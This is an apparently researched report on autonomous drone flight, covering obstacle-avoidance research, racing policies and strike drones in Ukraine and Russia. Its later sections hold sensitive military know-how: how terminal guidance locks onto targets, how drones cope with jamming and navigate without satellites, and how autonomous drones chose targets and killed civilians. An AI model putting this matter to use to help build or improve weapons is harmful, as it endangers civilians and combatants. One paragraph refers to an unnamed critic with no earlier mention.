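Drones conventionally avoid obstacles by building a three-dimensional map from sensor readings and planning a path through it, which is slow. One such system, which Loquercio's team used for comparison, took 65 milliseconds to process each picture. It also needed two or three sightings of an obstacle before adding it to the map, because single readings were unreliable. In forests like those the team flew in, the best systems of this kind had averaged no more than 2.29 metres per second.

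The team replaced the map and the planner with a neural network, which learned in simulation by imitating an "expert". The expert was a planning program with a complete model of the surroundings, the drone's exact position and speed, and as much computing time as it needed. A real drone has none of these, so the network received only the drone's estimated speed and orientation, the direction it should fly in, and a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

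A drone can often pass an obstacle on either side. If some of the expert's examples go left of a tree and others go right, a network that learns the average will fly into the trunk. The expert therefore collected many good paths for each situation, and the network learned to propose three, each with an estimated risk of collision. The drone starts along the best one and repeats the process about 24 times a second.

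Depth images also made it easier to move from simulation to reality. A simulated forest doesn't look much like a real one in a colour image, but it does in a depth image. The team calculated depth from pairs of simulated camera images, so the training images had the same gaps and noise as those from a real depth camera.

The real drone made 56 flights in places it had not seen in training, including forests, snowy slopes and ruins. In natural surroundings it never crashed at three or five metres per second. It completed eight of ten flights at seven metres per second and 60 percent at ten. Both failures at seven happened when the drone was turning so fast that obstacles came into view too late. At ten, it mostly crashed near openings less than a metre wide.

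In an aircraft hangar, the drone flew through a gap of about 80 centimetres on all six attempts. A commercial drone, the Skydio R1, failed all three of its attempts, stopping in front of the gap twice and hitting the wall once. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Skydio was following a person and the team couldn't set its speed.

Imitation is limited by the expert being copied, which often failed to find a safe path at ten metres per second or more, even with full knowledge of the obstacles. Researchers still use the method, though not always for speed. The drone in *Neural-Primitive* (2026) flew to a target 60 metres away in an unknown forest within 12 seconds and reached 6.1 metres per second. In denser woods, it flew through gaps of less than 80 centimetres.

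### Training through the equations of flight

In *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a drone's neural network without an expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't use the simulator's equations, so it has to find out by trial and error how to adjust the network. Zhang's simulator is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change to any number in the network would change the drone's later path, and therefore its score. It can then adjust all the numbers to improve the score. According to *Back to Newton's Laws* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, this took a tenth as many simulated samples as a standard reinforcement learning method.

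The score penalises the drone for straying from its target speed, for jerky flight and for approaching obstacles. One part of the obstacle penalty is

$$v_c \cdot \max(1 - x,\, 0)^2$$

where x is the gap between the drone and the nearest obstacle in metres, and $v_c$ is the speed at which the drone is approaching it. Half a metre from a tree, a drone approaching at ten metres per second gets a penalty of 2.5. If it is flying past the tree or away from it, the penalty is zero, so the drone can pass close to obstacles but not rush at them.

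Training was unstable at first because the calculated effects of early commands grew too large over a long simulated flight. Training also penalised the drone for failing to avoid obstacles that were still too far away to see. Zhang's team solved both problems by reducing the weight of later consequences by about 60 percent for each second between a command and its effect.

The rest of the system is crude. The simulator treats the drone as a single point and fills its world with boxes, balls, cylinders and flat surfaces. The network's depth image is only 16 by 12 pixels. Larger images improved results in training but worsened them in testing, possibly because the network came to depend on details that a noisy real camera doesn't capture. The network is small enough to run on a $21, 11-gram computer aboard a 365-gram drone.

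The drone flew through a real forest at up to 20 metres per second, twice the speed of the 2021 drone. The paper reports a 90 percent success rate in complex unknown environments, but 20 metres per second was the maximum speed, so that rate doesn't necessarily apply to flights that fast. The 2024 version of the paper gives 60 percent for the best earlier method, a figure missing from the published abstract.

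Zhang's drone can also fly without estimating its position or speed. Most of MonoRace's software is devoted to that estimation. The team tested one version without these estimates, one that got its speed from a motion-capture system and one that estimated its speed from camera images. Each made ten flights at each of three target speeds, up to ten metres per second. The first two never crashed, while the third crashed more often at higher speeds. The network apparently infers the drone's speed from its recent commands and the effect of air resistance. It still needs the drone's orientation and the direction in which to fly.

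### Planning a fast path and a safe one

A cautious planner makes sure the drone can always stop within space it already knows to be empty. In a forest this is very restrictive, because trees hide most of what lies behind them. *FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and Everett, 2020) let the drone plan a fast path through space it hadn't yet seen, provided it always had a second path ready that stayed entirely in known free space. If the way ahead is blocked, the drone takes the second path. It still has to respect the braking limit, but it no longer slows down for obstacles that may not be there. The paper's drone reached 7.8 metres per second.

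SUPER, a drone from the University of Hong Kong (HKU), combines this idea with a much better sensor. Its lidar measures distances with laser pulses and, according to HKU (2025), detects obstacles up to 70 metres away. The braking formula would allow more than 50 metres per second at that range, so for large obstacles the sensor no longer limits the drone's speed. SUPER plans directly from the lidar's measured points, which saves computing time. HKU's *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025) reports speeds of more than 20 metres per second in real flights and a failure rate 35.9 times lower than that of the systems the team compared it with.

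SUPER is about as fast as Zhang's drone but weighs 1.5 kilograms, roughly four times as much. In return, it always has a planned path that is safe as long as its map is correct. A neural network comes with no such guarantee. Engineers can test it on many obstacles, but they can't point to the path it would take if the next gap turned out to be closed.

### Obstacles on the racecourse

Racing policies have difficulty with obstacles partly because they are usually rewarded for getting closer to the next gate. This works well on an empty course, but if something blocks the direct line, the drone may have to fly away from the gate to get round it and lose reward. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained policies with this kind of reward on two simulated courses. The policies completed 98 and 100 percent of their runs without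 obstacles, but none with obstacles.

A reward for avoiding obstacles creates the opposite problem, because the drone learns to fly round the gates, which a depth camera also detects as obstacles. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, balanced the two rewards and made the training harder in stages. The drone first learned to fly an empty course, then a course with randomly placed obstacles at low speed, and finally one with more obstacles at full speed. When the team trained the policy on the hardest version from the start, it never completed a lap.

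The finished policy succeeded in all ten simulated trials on each of three courses. With five obstacles between each pair of gates, the most the team tried, it succeeded in 70 to 80 percent of trials. The real drone then flew each course three times, with the obstacles in different places, at up to eight metres per second, and completed all nine flights. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, since a drone that crashed on one flight in four would still complete nine in a row about one time in 13. The flights took place indoors, and a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position.

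Sun's policy can handle new obstacles but not a new course. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, investigated why racing policies have this weakness. They added a gate to the figure-of-eight course a policy had trained on, placing it on the path the policy already flew. The policy could have kept flying the same path, but it crashed after passing through the new gate. Another policy turned right after the first gate of an unfamiliar course because that was the correct turn on its training course. Policies like these seem to have memorised a sequence of movements rather than learned how to fly through gates.

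Green's team therefore trained one policy on many courses at once. A program generated each course by drawing a smooth closed curve and placing gates along it, which ensured that a drone could fly the course. Once the policy stopped improving on a course, the program replaced it with a new one, about 3,000 times in total. The policy completed 69.8 percent of its runs on courses it had never seen, compared with 2.4 percent for the best earlier method and zero for policies trained on a single course. It was only 14.5 percent slower than policies trained for each specific course. It succeeded every time on four real courses.

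These courses were new to the policy, but it received the exact positions of the next two gates, and in the real flights a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. A second version used images and completed 60.8 percent of its runs, but only in simulation, and the simulator drew the next gate brighter than the others, which a real camera wouldn't do. Green's team also hasn't tested the policy with moving gates or new obstacles.

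### Wires, darkness and smoke

Thin objects are hard to detect. A depth camera with two lenses measures distance by finding the same point in two pictures, and a wire or twig gives it little to match. When Zhang's team shrinks its depth images, it keeps the nearest reading from each block of pixels, so a thin branch stays in the image if the camera detected it. HKU says that SUPER can avoid objects only 2.5 millimetres thick, such as power lines. But its laser pulses spread out with distance and can miss a wire, so the drone probably can't detect one from 70 metres away. If it detected the wire only at ten metres, the braking limit would drop back to 19 metres per second, though a wire is narrow enough to dodge.

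SUPER also flies through dense forest at night, because its lidar supplies its own light. Cameras depend on the lighting, as the racing teams found. Loquercio and colleagues report that featureless snow also made depth images very noisy for conventional planners.

Smoke is probably harder for lidar to handle than darkness. It scatters both daylight and laser light, so a lidar may detect the smoke instead of the wall behind it. HKU proposes using SUPER in disaster zones. Its announcement describes flights in forests, at night and at ancient sites, but none in smoke.

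### Obstacles that move

An approaching obstacle leaves a drone less distance to brake. If two identical drones fly straight at each other and detect each other at ten metres, each has five metres to stop. With the delay and deceleration used above, neither can safely fly faster than 13 metres per second.

Zhang's drone flew through a closing gate and avoided a swinging obstacle, although it had trained only with stationary ones. It reacts to each new depth image, 15 times a second, using a network with a short memory, and has no software for predicting where things will go. The team also trained a version for groups, representing the other drones as moving balls during training. Six real drones, three on each side of a narrow gate, then all swapped sides without communicating. They waited, followed one another and backed away to let others through. A motion-capture system gave each drone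 its own speed and direction of travel, but each drone could detect the others only with its own camera.

Racing opponents are harder to avoid because they are fast and may block the way on purpose. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), from another racing team, describes a crash in a multi-drone final and notes that no team had true collision avoidance. Pasumarti's team, like Geles and colleagues, trained racing policies against each other. It used two policies and dropped the reward for getting closer to the gate. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashing and for turning sharply.

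The policies learned to fly fast, overtake and block without any specific reward for doing so. On a simulated course, one policy reached 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent, but no more than 8.7 once the opponent had crashed and winning no longer required risks. Across four simulated courses, two with obstacles, policies trained with this method won 91 percent of their races against policies trained in other ways.

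The policy did worse against unfamiliar opponents. It crashed in all three real races against one of the weakest policies, twice when it had a clear lead, and each race ended in a draw. The other drone flew erratically, which the policy had never encountered in training. It had no camera either. As in the races of Geles and colleagues, a motion-capture system supplied the opponent's position, and the policy had learned the positions of the fixed obstacles by crashing into them in simulation.

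### Search, inspection and delivery

The developers mostly have civil uses in mind. Loquercio and colleagues suggest exploration, delivery and filming, and Zhang and colleagues mention search and rescue and the exploration of other planets. HKU would like drones to inspect power lines, monitor forests, look for survivors in collapsed buildings and carry supplies to hard-to-reach places. SUPER's code is public, and Ren, Zhu and colleagues report in *SUPER* (2025) that the system has also tracked objects by day and night. Flying through unknown buildings has military uses too, as in Lanius, an Israeli loitering munition.

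For most civil jobs, the drones would have to become more reliable. Loquercio's straight test flights were 40 metres long, and a search of a large building could involve many stretches of that length. If a drone has a 90 percent chance of completing each one, its chance of completing ten in a row is 35 percent. It could improve its odds by flying more slowly, and an inspection drone usually has time to do so.

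## What autonomy does in strike drones today

Strike drones do much less on their own than the research drones that fly through forests. Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that soldiers in Ukraine still flew their drones by hand in June 2026, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch of the flight. American drone autonomy "still requires significant pilot involvement", according to Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*.

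The software in strike drones does up to three jobs: it tracks a marked target after the radio link fails, navigates without satellite signals, and recognises classes of object such as tanks or trucks. Armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for tracking, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

### Why jamming created the demand

A jammer transmits powerful noise on the frequencies a drone uses to drown out the pilot's commands or the satellite signals. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think-tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers about the problem. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russia has large stations that jam wide areas and portable jammers with a range of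 200 or 300 metres that protect a single valuable object.

At 100 km/h, a drone takes nine seconds to cover the last 250 metres. If it loses its link at that distance and flies straight on, it may still hit a parked tank, but a truck travelling at 40 km/h will have moved 100 metres in that time.

Hills and buildings also block radio signals, and Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who then commanded Ukraine's drone forces, complained that Ukraine's own jammers often interfered with its drones. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds in the radio link, during which the same truck moves 22 to 33 metres, so the pilot has to guess where it is now.

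Fibre-optic control prevents jamming without any autonomy. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. At least in the National Guard, the main response to jamming has been to keep the pilot in control through a cable.

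However, the cable adds weight, leaves less capacity for explosives and shortens the flight, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Software avoids these problems, but once the radio link fails, nobody can see what the drone is flying towards or call it off.

### Holding a marked target

Once the pilot has marked a target in the video, terminal guidance searches each new frame for the same object and steers the drone towards it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated this to CSIS on a moving truck. When the pilot flipped a switch, a red square appeared around the truck and the software took over the flying. In another widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts.

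The software can follow a target without identifying it. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing strike drone made of foam and plywood, tracks a moving patch that stands out from its background. It can't distinguish a tank from a lorry, according to CSIS's report on Russia. This task is much easier than MonoRace's because the drone needs neither a map nor an accurate estimate of its own position. The tracking is presumably also easy to disrupt, since something similar may pass in front of the target.

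Russia uses this simple guidance on a large scale. CSIS found that all mass-produced versions of the Molniya have basic functions of this kind. It cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. Russia launched about 400 Lancets in the same month. The Lancet is a loitering munition that costs around $50,000, while a Molniya originally cost about $300 and the best-equipped ones cost about $5,000.

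In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By August 2026 a large share of modern Ukrainian drones had target lock, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider article, reports his statement without a figure.

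Several companies supply the technology. The Fourth Law sells a module that fits many kinds of drone and costs $50 to $100. F-Drones, the maker of the five-inch strike drone, also builds the Litavr, which follows a target after the operator chooses it. The Hornet, from the American company Perennial Autonomy, communicates with its operator by satellite. Zhluktenko says a sharp manoeuvre or a steep dive can break the connection, so the Hornet needs target lock even where nobody is jamming it.

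Terminal guidance also reduces the skill a pilot needs. Soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS. An army short of trained pilots might want it for that reason alone.

Outside observers often find it hard to tell whether software or a person steered a drone's final approach. A Lancet operator described a function called "Ira" that takes over at this stage. But when the Lancet's manufacturer credited the weapon with attacks on fast Ukrainian sea drones, Ukrainian specialists studied the footage and told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

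### Navigating without satellites

A long-range drone can lose its satellite signals hours before it reaches its target. It can then navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain. Each match corrects the drift that has built up since the last one, as gates do for MonoRace.

CSIS describes Ukrainian long-range drones that navigate this way through a 60-kilometre belt of Russian jamming, often along routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser known as "Flash", has warned that Russia has a similar system (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*).

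The term "semi-autonomous" can describe strike drones that automate different parts of the flight. In an FPV drone with terminal guidance, a person flies most of the route and software flies the final approach. Ukraine's Lyutyi, which attacks oil refineries deep inside Russia, flies parts of the route by itself, but its operators mostly steer the final approach by hand.

Neither kind of software chooses the target. In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones to Russian air bases in lorries. People had chosen the targets before takeoff. When some drones lost their signal, they continued along a programmed route and hit their assigned targets, according to 24 Канал.

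### Recognising classes of target

Recognition software searches the camera image for objects that look like the examples in its training data. CSIS reports that Ukrainian systems once worked at about 300 metres and now average one kilometre in combat, or two in ideal conditions. The extra distance lets the drone lock on before it comes within range of a portable jammer.

One Ukrainian product, ZIR, recognises infantry, artillery and tanks, as well as civilian cars and minivans. This is useful to an army whose enemy travels in civilian cars, but the software can't determine who is inside, or whether a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender.

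Fog, darkness, camouflage and crowded city streets all make recognition less reliable. The effect of decoys, such as inflatable tanks, is less clear. CSIS says the software can detect decoys that fool the human eye, but also calls decoys one of the most pressing problems for automatic recognition. Both could be true of different decoys, but its report gives no test results for either claim.

In most Ukrainian systems, the software suggests a target and a person confirms it. But in March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described Bumblebee drones, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, that can pick out a particular target and attack it with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). This doesn't mean the brigade lets the drones choose targets without a pilot.

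### How often guided drones hit

The most widely quoted evidence for terminal guidance comes from CSIS's interviews in Ukraine. *ADF must master the fight tonight before betting on tomorrow's autonomy* (2026), an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, cites higher figures but casts doubt on them.

| Drones | Claimed success rate | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
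| Most cheap FPV missions | 10–15% | Front-line operators |
| FPV missions by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators |
| Strikes without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | Ukrainian military and company interviewees |
| Strikes with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Ukrainian military and company interviewees |
| Drones that lock on and strike by themselves | 80–100% | Unnamed reports from the field |

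CSIS concludes that autonomous navigation, which in these drones mainly means terminal guidance, makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, though the ranges it gives work out to 3.5 to 8 times. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the improvement is only 1.4 to 2.7 times. So part of the benefit probably comes from making up for inexperienced pilots, who also fail for reasons other than jamming.

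The rates may not be based on the same flights either. A drone can crash, get lost or run out of battery before its pilot finds a target to mark. If pilots mark a target with half the drones they launch, and 80 percent of those drones hit it, the manufacturer can truthfully claim a hit rate of 80 percent even though only 40 percent of the drones launched hit a target. CSIS doesn't say which rate its interviewees meant.

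Even when the drone hits its target, it does not always destroy it. Operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily a weak spot. The interviewees agreed with one another, but some also worked for companies that sell the software, and they may all have been repeating the same estimate.

The Strategist's article calls many of these products "bootleg adaptations", in which an added computer imitates a pilot's stick movements to keep the target in the middle of the picture. According to the article, they tend to wobble in flight and get confused by complicated surroundings, and they are often less accurate than a skilled pilot.

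His evidence is indirect, however. He mapped how scientific papers cite one another and found a dense network behind manual FPV flight, but only a thin one behind autonomous racing and cheap terminal guidance. He concludes that the technology is immature and doesn't expect robust autonomy on a large scale before 2026 to 2028. But companies at war have good reasons not to publish, and Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, so one would expect a thin literature whether or not the products work. His doubts are reasonable because nobody has published a proper trial, but the citation map adds little support for them.

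Armies would have reason to adopt terminal guidance even if it hit far less than 80 percent of the time, so its spread is weak evidence for that figure. If a $400 drone hits 15 percent of the time, each hit uses up about $2,700 worth of drones. Adding a $100 guidance module raises the price to $500, but the drone then costs less per hit if it hits more than about 19 percent of the time. Including the explosive, the crew and other costs would favour the more accurate drone even more.

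### The Gauntlet tests

The United States has tested strike drones in a more organised way through its Drone Dominance Program, which aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027 and has so far focused on cheap strike drones. It selects suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the companies' drones. The first took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026 and led to orders for about 30,000 drones.

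In the second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson, Colorado, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). One category, "deep strike", tested long-range attacks, and the other, "close quarters battle", tested drones in confined spaces. Officials announced that all 11 models tested at long distance had reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of the drones in the first Gauntlet had reached ten. The drones have clearly improved, but it is hard to tell by how much, because the first figure counts models and the second may count individual drones.

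Perennial Autonomy won the deep-strike category of the Pentagon's drone competition. Neros, which competitive drone racers founded in 2023, won the close-quarters category and came third in deep strike with the same drone. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, out of a planned total of about 60,000, as Terrill (2026) reports in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*.

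Neros says its drone has terminal guidance that flies it to "an operator-selected target". Perennial says its own is capable of "precise, autonomous engagement" in "heavily contested conditions", which could mean the same thing or considerably more. The announced results are rankings, distances and orders, with no hit rates and no comparison of performance with and without jamming.

The Pentagon may well have better data than anyone has published. The second Gauntlet averaged about 80 sorties per drone model. If every sortie was an attempt to hit a target, that would be enough to measure a 75 percent hit rate to within about ten percentage points. To find out what the guidance contributes, testers would also have to fly the same drone with the guidance switched off.

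### Which AI models fit on a drone

Today's strike drones run small, specialised software. A general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, might be able to interpret an unfamiliar scene, follow complicated instructions or notice that something is wrong. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines whether such models could run on drones in places where the enemy jams communications.

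Small models can run on board and react quickly, but they can't handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large models are better at such decisions, though their reliability in varied conditions is not yet proven. They also need more memory and computing power than a small drone can carry. MonoRace's policy has about 10,000 parameters, which take up about 40 kilobytes at four bytes each, while a model with 100 billion parameters would need 100 gigabytes even at one byte each.

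If an army ran a large model on a computer elsewhere and connected the drone by radio, a jammer could cut the drone off from the model, just as jammers now cut drones off from their pilots. Large models are also slow. If one takes a second to respond, a drone flying at 20 metres per second will have moved 20 metres. That delay might be acceptable for planning a route, but not for following a truck.

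GovAI therefore expects militaries to combine the two. The most sophisticated autonomy will probably appear first in drones that use outside computers and in small numbers of large, expensive aircraft. Cheap mass-produced drones will have more limited software on board.

The study estimates that models as capable as today's best will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones. This assumes that current hardware limits and efficiency trends continue. The estimate covers only whether a drone could carry the model, which would also have to be fast enough and good enough at the task. GovAI recommends that the United States keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future.

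An army that accepts more mistakes can field autonomous systems sooner. GovAI expects less robust systems to appear earlier, especially where no civilians or friendly troops are present, though Russia appears to have used one in a city.

### Attacks without a human choice of target

Weapons that find their own targets are older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, searches an area for radars whose positions nobody knew before launch, detects one by its transmissions, and dives on it. Recognising a vehicle or a person in a camera image is much harder, and the recent allegations concern weapons that do this.

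The best-known early case is from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters there the year before. The panel described the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator, but did not document a particular attack in which one had selected its target. Many news reports still treated the Libyan case as the first time a drone had killed people autonomously, a claim that remains unproven. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, confirm that the drone was deployed in Libya, but warn that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used autonomous modes in combat.

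There is more evidence about the V2U, a Russian drone that CSIS thinks is "likely" fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists examined V2Us that Ukraine had intercepted in October and November 2025. They found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but no modem or other external communication system. CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and attacked.

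V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025, after the incident, still had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have redirected the drones in May. The later models are better evidence of autonomy, since nobody could have steered them in flight.

The strongest case so far is from Zaporizhzhia in southern Ukraine. On 3 July 2026, Костенко (2026) reported in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* that Beskrestnov had warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya there in large numbers. Three days later, one exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

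According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Russian operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where its software picked the final target. Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached one because it failed to get round a building next to the station. It seems to have chosen a target by itself but lacked the obstacle avoidance that research drones have had for years.

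Ukrainian investigators give several reasons for thinking that no pilot was involved. The drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal one transmitted no radio signals. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the investigators could also read the recognition software, which was unencrypted, and that it listed the kinds of object the drone was to attack.

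The missing antennas make a remote pilot very unlikely, but a drone that flies to a fixed point doesn't need an antenna either. The code is better evidence of target selection because it shows that the drone was built to choose among objects. Neither the missing antennas nor the code shows what the drone chose in its last seconds.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from the Ukrainian side. Reporters from The New York Times saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the small Nvidia computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the article does not show the fatal drone's wreckage. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, therefore presents the conclusion that the drone was fully autonomous as what experts "believe". That conclusion is probably right, but no independent investigator has confirmed it.

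Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose only what to hit there. The drone was probably still an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, because nobody had marked a tank and nobody could see or stop the drone as it approached. One could argue, however, that the station was the target and the tank only the point of impact.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were also testing weapons in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody had reported any deaths from attacks with these weapons when Meduza published its account in August.

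## Dual use and the routes from racing research to weapons

The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 lacked the obstacle avoidance that researchers had published years before. A weapons manufacturer could in principle add it by reading the papers, copying the code or hiring the researchers, but it is harder to establish whether any has done so.

### What dual use means

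An object, a piece of software or a research finding is dual use if it is fit for both civil and military purposes. Taken literally, this definition covers lorries, boots and weather forecasts, so the label alone is very little evidence of danger. In arguments about drone research, people use the term to mean three different things.

In export law, a dual-use item is a civil product, program or set of technical data that a government controls because armies could use it too. A company or university may need a licence to send it abroad. Governments list these items by their technical properties, so a motor that fits a racing drone and a strike drone equally well may not be on any list. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss researchers warn about autonomous weapons*, a University of Zurich project with an outside company needs permission from both the university and the State Secretariat for Economic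 Affairs if it involves dual-use goods.

Ethics committees consider whether a researcher can foresee that a result will help somebody do harm. Biologists call such work "dual-use research of concern". The American government's definition covers only results that others could misapply directly. This limit matters because almost any finding could help some harmful project a little. A paper can raise this concern even if its author needs no licence to publish it.

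The third meaning of "dual use" is civil research that a military pays for. In this sense, the term describes only who paid for the research. A drone that can fly through a ruined house is equally useful to soldiers whoever funded it.

Good evidence that racing contributed to a weapon would show the same part, program or method in racing and later in the weapon, or the same person working on both in that order, since two machines can resemble each other without any connection. It would also show whether the link began with the sport, in which people fly the drones, or with research on autonomous racing.

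### Hardware

The route from racing to weapons is clearest for parts. The first Ukrainian strike drones were racing drones with explosives attached, and Neros, the American manufacturer that won the close-quarters category of the second Gauntlet, also began with racing parts. Its founders, Soren Monroe-Anderson and Olaf Hichwa, spent their teens building racing drones from kits and components ordered almost entirely from China, according to The Star's *Sky's the limit for drone whizzes* (2025). They then built drones for Ukrainian forces in Monroe-Anderson's parents' garage.

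Nearly all the motors, propellers, batteries, radios and cameras they had relied on came from Shenzhen. To sell to the American military, Neros had to prove that its drones contained no critical Chinese components, so it built a new supply chain in the United States. At the end of 2025, about 20 technicians were assembling roughly 2,000 drones a month, largely by hand. A factory that Hichwa visited in Shenzhen made that many in two days.

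The American government has since put a lot of money into closing this gap. Smith (2026), in *Neros Awarded $500M Army IDIQ for Archer Attritable Drones*, reports that the Army gave Neros a contract worth up to $500 million, which runs until June 2031. The Army wants drones of this type for less than $2,000 each. At that price, $500 million would buy at least 250,000, though some of the money will go to testing, training and support equipment. Terrill (2026), in *Neros to expand domestic drone production with $450M Pentagon loan*, reports that Neros also got a Pentagon loan in November to expand production.

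Lanius, a small Israeli strike drone made by Elbit Systems for use in and around buildings, is also based on a racing quadcopter, according to Lappin (2022).

None of this required research on autonomous racing, which mostly uses the same kinds of frame and motor as the sport. MonoRace and some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia carried small Nvidia computers, but Nvidia sells these for many kinds of robots and cameras, so this shows only that the drones share a supplier.

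### Code

Many FPV strike drones stabilise themselves with open-source flight-control software that enthusiasts wrote for racing and stunt flying.

For more advanced software, the nearest documented case again involves Neros. The Dronecode Foundation, which supports open-source drone technology, announced that the company had joined. Hichwa said Neros was working the latest Pixhawk Open Standards into its "autonomy stack", the software that flies the drone. These standards mostly specify how a drone's electronic parts connect, and don't cover how it finds a gate or avoids a tree.

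Their history does, however, lead back to a racing researcher, Davide Scaramuzza, who heads the University of Zurich laboratory that built Swift. Swissinfo reports that he once led a European project that developed an autopilot now used by millions. This is probably PX4, an open-source autopilot developed in Zurich alongside the Pixhawk hardware and now maintained by the Dronecode Foundation. If so, a weapons manufacturer is building on work from the same circle of researchers without having needed to contact any of them.

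Code from racing and forest-flight laboratories is harder to trace. The code for SUPER, the lidar drone from Hong Kong, is public, and a company that used it in a weapon would have little reason to say so. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so. Such evidence could still turn up in wreckage, since Ukrainian investigators read the recognition software of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia.

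### Lanius and the Zurich laboratory

A company can adopt a published method without copying any code, so methods are even harder to trace. Lanius is the closest to a known case.

In Elbit's promotional film for the drone, soldiers are under attack in a bombarded town and one of them calls for Lanius. Eight small drones take off, approach the enemy fighters and kill them one by one. Scaramuzza told Swissinfo that he and his team were shocked when they saw the film. His university had released its own film, in which a drone darts through a forest, flies between buildings and enters through a window.

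Lanius weighs up to 1.25 kilograms at take-off, including a 150-gram payload, and can fly for seven minutes. It flies at up to 72 km/h outdoors, well below MonoRace's 102 km/h, and Lappin gives Lanius's speed without saying whether software or a person is flying it at the time. The racing airframe presumably appealed to Elbit because it is small and agile enough to fly inside buildings.

Lanius can take off, navigate and scout by itself. Elbit Systems adds that it can map buildings and detect and classify possible threats, but lists attacks as "man-in-the-loop", meaning that they involve a person. According to Swissinfo, Lanius is already technically capable of deciding to kill without a person. Both descriptions can be true, because a drone that can recognise a person and fly up to him needs only permission to attack. Elbit Systems' *LANIUS-X* describes a later version that also requires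 a person in the loop. Elbit Systems calls the drone's advantages "combat-proven", but this doesn't establish that its autonomous navigation worked in combat.

When Swissinfo's reporter asked how Lanius was connected to the Zurich research, Scaramuzza replied, "They use similar algorithms." He said there had been no direct contact or transfer of technology between his laboratory and Elbit, and he condemned any military use of his work. The university's press office confirmed the approval procedure for projects with companies, but that procedure doesn't rule out an informal route.

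Scaramuzza has a reputation to protect, so his denial is not conclusive. But he didn't play down the similarity, though he could have. A year before Lanius appeared, he also signed an appeal to the Swiss government against letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions. His account is credible, although he can speak only for his own side.

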